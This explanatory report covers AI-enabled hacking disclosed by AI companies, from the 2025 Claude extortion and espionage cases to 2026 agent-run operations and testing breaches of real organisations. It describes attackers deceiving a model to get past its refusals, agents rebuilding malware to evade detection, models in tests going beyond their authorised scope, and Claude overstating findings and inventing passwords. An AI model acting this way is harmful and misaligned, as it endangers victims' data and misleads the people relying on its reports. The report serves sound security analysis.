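# AI-enabled security breaches reported by AI companies, and how far language models can hack on their own

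## What autonomous hacking means and where the evidence comes from

Autonomous hacking is computer intrusion in which an AI system carries out the steps without a person choosing each one. The systems discussed here are language models, programs that produce text and code in response to text, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Since 2025, AI developers have reported two kinds of security breach involving these models. In some, criminals or state-backed groups used a model to attack a victim. In others, which came to light from July 2026, a model being tested on its hacking skills got into the systems of a real organisation that nobody had asked it to attack. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and how much a model has shown in an intrusion depends a good deal on what one counts.

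### How an intrusion proceeds

Most break-ins follow a similar course, whether a person or an AI carries them out. Suppose an attacker targets Brindlecote, an invented garden furniture maker with 200 employees. The attacker starts from outside, collecting staff names and checking which of the company's machines can be reached over the internet. One is an old server for remote logins.

The attacker then gets in, sometimes through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way of using the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no repair exists. An attacker can also get in without a software flaw, for example by guessing an employee's weak password or sending a convincing email that gets the employee to hand it over.

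Suppose the attacker gets into a sales clerk's account. That account gives access to very little, so the attacker next tries to gain more, for instance by finding an administrator's password. With that password, they move from machine to machine until they reach the one that holds the customer database. Finally, they steal data and sometimes do damage, such as locking Brindlecote out of its own files.

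MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which security teams use as a common vocabulary. It divides an intrusion into 14 stages, from reconnaissance to exfiltration (getting the data out) and impact. Some stages, such as avoiding detection, can go on throughout. The vocabulary works well enough for attacks that use AI, and MITRE has used it to catalogue an espionage campaign of September 2025 in which Claude did much of the hacking. But the catalogue has no way to record who or what made the decisions. For Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied accounts the company had banned. They matched all 13,873 malicious actions they observed to existing categories, but found no entry for a model that links the stages together or changes course by itself. The stages can therefore be used to measure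 how far an intrusion got, but measuring autonomy requires a separate scale.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only returns text. It can write a command that lists the machines on a network, but nothing happens until someone runs it. To make an agent, a developer adds software, called scaffolding, that runs the model's commands and returns the results to the model as text. The model uses each result to write its next command, and the loop continues until the model reaches the goal or a person stops it. Scaffolding can also give the model a web browser, a place to keep notes, or a way to start more copies of itself to do parts of the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses IBM's definition of agentic AI as a system that can accomplish a specific goal "with limited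 supervision".

This loop separates agents from older automation. Security staff and criminals have long used programs that scan thousands of addresses or try lists of passwords unattended. A programmer sets the steps of such a program beforehand, and it gets stuck when it meets something the programmer did not foresee. An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on the gap between automation and autonomy, warns that organisations which mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one may cut human oversight when they need it most.

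### Four degrees of autonomy

An attacker who wanted Brindlecote's customer records could use a model in four ways:

- Advice. The model answers questions, for example about what an old login server is likely to run. The attacker does everything else by hand.
- Tool-writing. The model writes a program or a deceptive email, and the attacker decides when to use it and on whom.
- Supervised operation. The model works as an agent and carries out long runs of steps, but a person makes the main decisions: whether to break in, whether to use the stolen passwords, what to take.
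- Full-chain operation. A person sets a goal at most, and the agent finds its own way from the first look at the company to the data.

Real intrusions mix these. An attacker may let an agent explore the network and still write the ransom note with ordinary chatbot advice.

*A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the research team at the security company Sophos, uses a different scale with three levels. In "AI-generated" attacks the human leads and the AI assists, in "AI-augmented" attacks they share the work, and in "AI-orchestrated" attacks the AI leads and the human sets the goal. The last level includes both supervised and full-chain operation, because it applies whether the agent carries out the whole intrusion or only part of it. Separating these two matters because the debate over how far models can hack alone is largely about the border between them. In February 2026 the *International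 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that nobody had reported a real-world end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system. It pointed to models that lost track of long sequences of steps and could not recover from simple errors. Five months later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Some researchers use a much less demanding definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, defines an autonomous cyber attack as progress from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit. At Brindlecote, that would cover only part of getting in, so a model could meet the definition without being able to find the customer database.

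Autonomy is also distinct from skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, draws the same distinction and criticizes most evaluations of autonomy for relying on capability benchmarks. A hacking agent that runs unattended for days may achieve nothing, and a very capable one may stop for approval before every break-in because the attacker built it to. So even if a person approved each stage of a known attack, the model may not have needed the approval.

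### What "90% of the work" can mean

Suppose a person and an agent steal records from Brindlecote together. The agent runs for nine hours. The person spends seven hours setting it up beforehand, then two hours reading its findings and approving its actions. The person makes four of the five decisions that shape the attack: choosing Brindlecote as the target, approving the break-in, approving the use of the stolen passwords and picking the records to copy. The agent decides only which server to search first.

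| What one counts | Agent | Person | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Hours, without preparation | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Hours, with preparation | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Main decisions | 1 | 4 | 20% |

All four rows describe the same attack. Counting commands makes the agent look most autonomous, partly because failed commands count too. An agent that tries 500 wrong passwords has run 500 more commands without getting any further. The figure for hours depends on when one starts counting. Counting decisions comes closest to what people usually mean by autonomy, but it requires a judgement about which decisions matter. If every choice of the next command counted as a decision, the agent's share would rise back towards 90%.

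The same problem affects published figures. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude and a GPT model. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, which relays a study by the firm Gambit Security, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, ran about 75% of the remote commands. The attacker typed 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about one prompt for every five commands and an average of 32 prompts per session, so the attacker supervised the work fairly closely even though Claude Code ran most of the remote commands.

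The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed 80 to 90 percent of "tactical work" to the AI and 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" to humans. These percentages have different bases, since choosing victims is effort but not tactical work, so they can't be added into one total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the 80 to 90 percent figure as a share of the "effort involved in an intrusion", which is a broader claim.

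### Misuse cases and testing breaches

In a misuse case, a person deliberately uses a model against a victim. In a testing breach, a model under evaluation breaks into a real outside system, or tries to, without anyone asking for that. This can happen when a developer invents a company as the target of an exercise and happens to give it a real company's name, and the model finds the real company online and attacks it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the fictional target shared its name with a working website.

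The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a testing breach of its own in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* distinguishes between harm from deliberate misuse of publicly available models and harm that arises when agents in research settings go beyond their authorised scope. The two cases differ in the version of the model used as well as in intent. Someone misusing a model usually has the public version and must get past its safeguards, whereas developers and testers remove some safeguards on purpose.

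Analysts quoted in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) pointed out that the model in each testing breach was pursuing an objective that people had assigned, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model with its own goal in the runs it reviewed. But the models worked out for themselves how to achieve the objective, and in some cases also found the victim, so a testing breach can rank higher on the scale of autonomy than a deliberate attack by a state.

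### How developers test hacking skills

The most common exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario, hides a piece of data (the flag) on another machine, and lets the model choose how to retrieve it. Success is easy to score because the model either returns the flag or does not. A cyber range is a larger, realistic simulation of a computer network on which people or models practise attacks. The two formats overlap. In a notice about tests run by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) describes an AISI range in which agents had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag.

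Testers run such exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. The isolation can be partial. In the July test, AISI isolated its agents from the institute's other systems but deliberately gave them internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. The agents reached real people and organisations without breaking out of the sandbox.

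Released models normally run with cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block requests for help with attacks. Developers switch these off for many tests because if a filtered model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the skill or the filter may have stopped it. A failure caused by the filter gives no reassurance about what an attacker could do with the model after getting past the filter. Developers also want to know what a model can do before release, while they are still deciding which safeguards it needs. OpenAI describes this as estimating "maximal cyber capabilities". Testing without filters is even more important for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's filters.

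A model with its classifiers switched off may still refuse harmful requests, because it is also trained to do so. Testers can leave that training in place or weaken it. In the incidents that Anthropic reported, the models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training, and were not the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes uses. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face ran without production classifiers and also had reduced refusals.

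Such tests therefore measure what a model can do without safeguards, and a customer may get much less from the same model. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the breach as unsafe. Both claims may well be right, but the breaches provide no evidence for them because the safeguards were off. Anthropic also acknowledges that testing without safeguards is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

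### Five kinds of evidence

Company case reports give the closest view of a single attack. The developer can see both the attacker's instructions and the model's actions, so it can tell which decisions the attacker made and which it left to the model. A victim usually cannot. However, the developer sees only the use of its own model, as Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report. When an attacker uses two companies' models, as the one in Mexico did, each company sees only part of the attack. Developers also choose which cases to publish.

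Counts of banned accounts cover many more attackers and show what they ask models to do, but they leave out everyone the developer failed to catch. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, chosen because the company knew enough about them to classify their actions. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk they found.

Testing breaches are the most direct evidence that a model can get into a real system with no person choosing the steps. But there are few of them, and nobody designed them as experiments. Anthropic urges caution in drawing conclusions from what it calls "three isolated incidents". In many of the runs, the model mistook its real target for part of the exercise, so those runs are a poor guide to what it would do if it knew the target was real.

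In controlled tests, researchers can give many models the same task, repeat it, and track progress over time. The weakness of these tests is that they differ from attacks on real targets, because a simulated network has only the defences its builders gave it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses capture-the-flag challenges only as "a proxy for discrete technical operations".

In work on real software, a model looks for unknown vulnerabilities in programs that people use. The software's makers can confirm and fix the vulnerabilities it finds, so success is hard to dispute. But this is evidence about only one part of an intrusion, and that part isn't always necessary. The models in Anthropic's three incidents got into real companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

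## The 2025 extortion and espionage cases, and how much the AI did alone

AI companies began to disclose attackers' use of their models in early 2024, well before anyone reported an agent breaking into a network. On 14 February, after a joint investigation, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated texts, looked for coding errors and ran basic coding tasks. The Russian group asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. The North Korean group looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text it could use in deceptive emails.

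OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of public tools without AI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers and reported no particularly novel technique. One of the Chinese groups had asked for help with code that looked malicious, and the model declined. On the scale of autonomy set out earlier, these uses of AI were advice with a little tool-writing. Neither company described a model running a command on a victim's computer.

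Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that attackers in March 2025 were still copying text out of chatbot conversations to build malware and deceptive emails. After Anthropic released Claude Code, his team saw attackers use it to write scripts faster. By the summer, one attacker was using it inside victims' networks.

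### The extortion operation

A criminal stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, labels the operation GTG-2002 and counts at least 17 organisations potentially affected in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Hacker News (2025) dates the thefts to July. The stolen material included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export rules. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Anthropic gave no figure for what the victims paid.

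The criminal used Claude Code at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, extracted passwords and helped the criminal move through the networks. It also wrote malware, some of it designed to get past security software. It then sorted the stolen data and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It wrote each victim a ransom note that cited the organisation's finances and the regulations it might have broken. For some victims it drew up a "profit plan" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files.

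The criminal supplied a standing file of instructions that set out preferred methods, rules for ranking targets and a false account of what the work was for. It is hard to tell how much else the criminal decided, because Anthropic has described the case in two ways. In August it wrote that Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks and which data to take. In its November report on a later case, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier operation and had directed the work.

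A model can make the plan while a person stays in charge, as when the person asks for a plan, reads it and tells the model to go ahead. Parts of the August account fit this reading, since they describe Claude Code giving guidance in real time during live break-ins. But Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated notes and summaries instead of the original logs, so nobody outside the company can count how often the criminal redirected or overruled the model. The case is best classed as supervised operation. It differed from earlier misuse because one person could run break-ins, data analysis and extortion against 17 organisations at about the same time.

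Anthropic banned the accounts, started work on a classifier for this kind of activity and passed technical details to partner organisations.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operation targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

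Press accounts differ on how many organisations the group breached. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, but about 30 was the number of targets. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number of breaches at four, or about 13% of the targets. Four fits "a handful", but the same article credits Anthropic's report with details that are not in it, such as a comparison with traditional campaigns needing "10-15 skilled operators".

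The attackers first built a framework, a program that ran Claude Code as part of a larger system. It divided each intrusion into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results over days. The attackers also connected Claude to security tools that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work because its training would otherwise have led it to refuse. After that, Klein told CyberScoop, an operator would enter a target and "click a button". Anthropic's account divides the work roughly as follows.

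| Stage | What Claude Code did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets and built the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weak points | Reviewed the findings |
| Getting in | Found vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and worked out which systems each one opened | Approved the use of stolen credentials |
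| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and ranked them by intelligence value | Made the final choice of what to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | Documented the attack as it went along | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

In its summary of the espionage case, Anthropic estimated that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign, apparently meaning the attack on a single target. Those points include most of the important decisions in an intrusion, including which data to take. In the extortion case, according to Anthropic's August account, Claude Code itself decided which data to take. The espionage campaign therefore may not have been the more autonomous of the two in terms of the decisions left to the AI, although Anthropic presented it as an escalation. The escalation is clearer in how long Claude worked between human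 instructions.

Anthropic gave two examples of this. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours getting into a database and sorting its contents, while the operator worked for five to 20 minutes. In both examples, Claude's share of the total time ranges from about 86%, if its shortest time is paired with the operator's longest, to about 99% in the reverse case.

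Claude also "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data, according to Anthropic's full report. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check all of its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company's shorter summary for a general audience mentions only occasional errors.

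Reviews of a few minutes seem too short for this checking. Some of it may have been quick, such as testing whether a password works, and Claude could have done some of it itself. The two examples may also come from runs that went well. Anthropic has not published how much time the attackers lost to false results, which would be one of the more useful numbers for judging how close such a system is to running without people.

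Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published its account on 13 November 2025. Two weeks later the US House Committee on Homeland Security asked the company to testify. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the committee's record of the hearing on 17 December, lists Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, as a witness.

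### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

Anthropic's full report applies the 80 to 90% figure only to "tactical" work, but its summary applies it to "the campaign". The summary's claim is broader because the campaign also included building the framework, which people did. Klein called the framework the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Anthropic has not reported how many hours it took to build, so readers cannot calculate a share that includes them.

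Anthropic based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary originally put the rate at thousands per second, but the company corrected it the next day. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

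This speed rules out a person typing every instruction, but it is weaker evidence that Claude chose every step, because ordinary software can also send several requests a second. The framework was a program, and by Anthropic's description it tracked the state of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and decided what to ask Claude based on earlier results. Some of the steps that no person chose may therefore have followed rules that a person had written in advance, as in older kinds of automation. Anthropic's report doesn't distinguish these steps from the ones Claude chose. It calls Claude the "orchestration system" in one paragraph and an "execution engine within a larger automated system" in the next.

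Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the figure than Anthropic did. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) compared it with experts' forecasts that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away and concluded that the timeline "just shrank". Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, "but you still need a human operator". He said this was why Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic.

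### Objections from security researchers

The most common complaint was that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Reports on hacking groups normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations see whether the same attacker has been in their networks. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in the UK, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender called the report's claims bold and speculative and said it lacked verifiable evidence. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who writes as djnn asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk.

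Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. Those organisations can search their own networks, which meets part of the objection, but the public still cannot test the account, and no recipient confirms it in the coverage. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but shared some of the concern about transparency. She wanted to know which tasks the AI had actually sped up, where it had invented results and how often people had to intervene. Answering those questions would require the prompts, code and failures, which Anthropic holds.

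In October 2025 the security firm Volexity described a group, believed to be linked to China, that appeared to use language models in its attacks. The Stack offered Volexity's report, which included indicators, as a better example than Anthropic's. But Volexity could not see the group's conversations with a model, so it inferred the use of AI from the pace and variety of the attacks and from decisions that made no sense. Anthropic saw the model's work directly, so it has a stronger kind of evidence about autonomy, although fewer people can inspect that evidence.

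Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic concedes in its report that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools and put their own effort into connecting them. Experts disagree about how much that connecting matters. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but said it was new for the AI to largely run the sequence by itself. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told the same outlet that the case looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

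Claude's use of common tools is weak evidence against the claim that it acted autonomously. Mitrokotsa's point would be decisive if Claude had only run scanners in a fixed order, but Anthropic reports that it also wrote exploits for the particular flaws it had found and worked out on its own which stolen password opened which system. A fixed script would have trouble doing either, at least in a network its author had never seen.

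The low success rate is a better reason for caution about how effective the system was. The attackers had breached only a handful of about 30 targets by the time Anthropic acted. But the rate is difficult to interpret because large technology companies and government agencies are hard targets, and there is no figure for how often the same group gets into such places by hand. Anthropic was also banning accounts throughout its ten-day investigation, which may have cut off some attacks still under way. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the account was probably overstated but counted the low success rate among the details that "ring true". If Anthropic had wanted only to impress, it could have left out both the success rate and the invented passwords.

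Others questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. This is one form of the wider charge that AI companies exaggerate. Such a motive is a reason to ask for the logs, but it isn't evidence of what happened on the networks.

None of these critics produced evidence that the intrusions had not taken place, and several accepted the outline of Anthropic's account while disputing its emphasis. The claim that Claude Code carried out long stretches of real intrusions, some of them successful, remains credible based on Anthropic's word and the detail of its account. The 80 to 90% figure is credible only as the company's rough estimate of Claude's share of the hands-on work after the framework was in place, not as its share of the whole campaign.

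The weakest claim is Anthropic's description of the attack as executed "without substantial human intervention". People built the system, picked the victims and approved each major step, and Klein's remarks show this more clearly than the report does. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) that human orchestration "still anchors key elements". The phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", from the title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), is closer to the facts as Anthropic reported them.

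### Who was behind it

Anthropic stated with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but gave no reasons in its report. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would likely want. He said the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that the company had other evidence it could not disclose.

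Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", and the Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. MITRE lists the attackers as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. Its entry draws on Anthropic's publications, so it is not independent confirmation.

Some researchers found the choice of tool odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, and the attackers may simply have wanted the model that worked best and expected to lose a few accounts. The attribution to Chinese state hackers is plausible, but outsiders are less able to assess it than the other main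 claims about the case. Working hours and holidays are easy to imitate, so the attribution depends mostly on overlaps with earlier groups, which Anthropic has not published.

A mistake made a few weeks before the campaign shows how attribution can go wrong. In late August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks or steals a victim's files for payment. ESET had found the program, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The code used an open-weight OpenAI model to inspect a computer's files, copy data and write a ransom note.

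The program turned out to be the work of researchers at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of their paper, told CyberScoop in *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded it during final testing. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they had not clearly marked it as academic work, and ESET took it for working ransomware made by criminals. But ESET had told CyberScoop at the time that it looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. ESET corrected the origin but continued to call it the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

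*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that its system carried out a ransomware attack from reconnaissance to extortion without human involvement. The test took place under controlled conditions and left out several things a real attacker would usually need, including moving from one machine to another and keeping access after the first break-in. PromptLock is therefore evidence that a fairly small open-weight model can drive parts of such an attack in a laboratory, but it is not a misuse case because there was no victim.

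ESET could tell from the code what the program did, but not who had written it or whether anyone had used it on a victim. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates the correction to only two days after the announcement. It came that quickly because ESET had described the program publicly and its creators were happy to claim it. Anthropic had much more evidence in September than a single file, since it could watch the operators over many sessions. But it has published nothing that would let an outsider recognise the group, and state hackers rarely correct the record.

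## Attacks with AI agents disclosed in 2026

The espionage group of September 2025 had to build its own system for running intrusions through Claude. A year later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) that this method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar software. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It deals with seven kinds of misuse, including surveillance and fraud, and describes five hacking operations at length.

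The hackers in these five cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are weaker than Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, though some may have gone undetected. It credits the safeguards on Mythos with greatly reducing the help that model can give.

Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse," so they don't show how often attackers work like this. The company's study of 832 banned accounts is better suited to that question.

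### A Russian espionage campaign

An operation that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 spied on the Ukrainian government, European ministries and embassies, drone makers and people connected to US foreign policy. Anthropic considers the methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. That attribution fits public reports linking the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic gives no start or end date for the campaign.

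The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. They stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. They took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. They also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used that access to target guests with links to Ukraine.

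CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's count also includes the attackers' planning and reconnaissance, so the number of break-ins may be lower.

Claude did some of the work in every phase. Agents built and ran deceptive email campaigns, ran commands on victims' machines, collected passwords and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Scheduled jobs copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Anthropic argues that rebuilding malware this way shifts the burden back onto defenders, because a new detection no longer slows the attackers for long. It qualifies this claim with "at least in theory" and gives no figure for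 how often the rebuilt malware went undetected on victims' computers.

This operation has the best outside support of the five. As Anthropic notes, Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi method, which it calls CaptiveCrunch, in July 2026. Microsoft's account supports Anthropic's description of how the thefts worked, but not its description of how much of the work Claude did.

### A search for new vulnerabilities in Changsha

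GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably in the city of Changsha, who ran AI agents that searched for vulnerabilities around the clock. Anthropic identified two of the operators as students at a university in Hunan province. It describes a larger team, although CyberScoop attributes the work to two undergraduates. The students were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

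The agents searched network and security products for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. Claude often overstated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign, so some of these may not be real. In a separate effort, the group found and confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product, but Anthropic does not mention any confirmation by the product's maker.

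The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also tried exploits on devices belonging to several governments, but Anthropic describes these only as attempts.

The operators worked alongside Claude during intrusions, while it explored the network and collected passwords. Anthropic writes that the operators concentrated this hands-on work "exclusively" on victims in China. This is hard to reconcile with the theft from Southeast Asia, unless agents carried it out without an operator's help. If so, it would be one of the more autonomous thefts in the report, but Anthropic gives no further details.

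### ShinyHunters and the data of 200 customers

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several clusters of suspected affiliates, which it collectively labels GTG-50014. They mostly got into systems with stolen passwords and access keys. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that the developers had left in the code.

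The most automated theft followed a breach at a software provider, through which the attackers extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the cloud systems of more than 40 companies. These tokens let the holder use an account without its password.

Anthropic ends its account of the episode with the sentence "AI agents performed nearly all of the work." Journalists interpret "the work" differently. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, applies it to the theft from the 200 customers, while Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, applies it to the copying of the tokens. Neither interpretation establishes who first broke into the provider, and Anthropic does not explain how it measured the work.

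The affiliates typically gave Claude a broad goal, such as using a stolen password to find valuable data, and let it write and run programs until it succeeded. The affiliates themselves often may not have understood the victim's systems.

An apparently less automated attack affected more organisations. The attacker used Claude to understand another software vendor's systems and to build tools for copying data in bulk, and stole data from thousands of the vendor's customers. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate for this reason, and notes that people directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

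Affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control electric vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic does not present this claim as fact. Anthropic names none of these victims, so outsiders cannot compare its account with theirs.

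### A lone activist and a raid on AI companies

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. That is a higher success rate than the Chinese espionage group had in 2025, but political parties and think tanks are usually easier targets than large technology companies. The activist stole 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including information about party donors and members. About 140,000 records came from one platform, and some of them gave people's political opinions. The activist combined such material with older leaks and published a search service where anyone could look up, by name, people linked to a political movement.

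Claude helped write an exploit for a previously undocumented vulnerability, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. For a month the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that customers' programs use to connect to a model. The activity therefore appeared to come from the keys' owners and was billed to their accounts.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, the attacker stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The attacker then took keys from a company that supplied AI services and targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker was trying to get access to a Claude model before its release, but every attempt failed.

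| Operation | What people decided | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Each target, and changes to the agents' standing instructions | Supervised operation, with unattended stretches |
| Changsha group | What to research, and many of the steps during intrusions | Supervised operation, with an unattended search for vulnerabilities |
| Theft from 200 customers | The broad goal, and possibly the first break-in | Between supervised and full-chain operation |
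| Lone activist | The targets, and particular tasks for the agents | Supervised operation |
| Raid on AI companies | The targets and the method to repeat against them | Between supervised and full-chain operation |

Anthropic rates the activist higher than this, among the operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. But it also describes the activist developing an exploit with Claude and giving agents specific jobs, which sounds more like close supervision. According to Anthropic, people in all five cases still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit.

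### Google's report of a break-in system with no human in the loop

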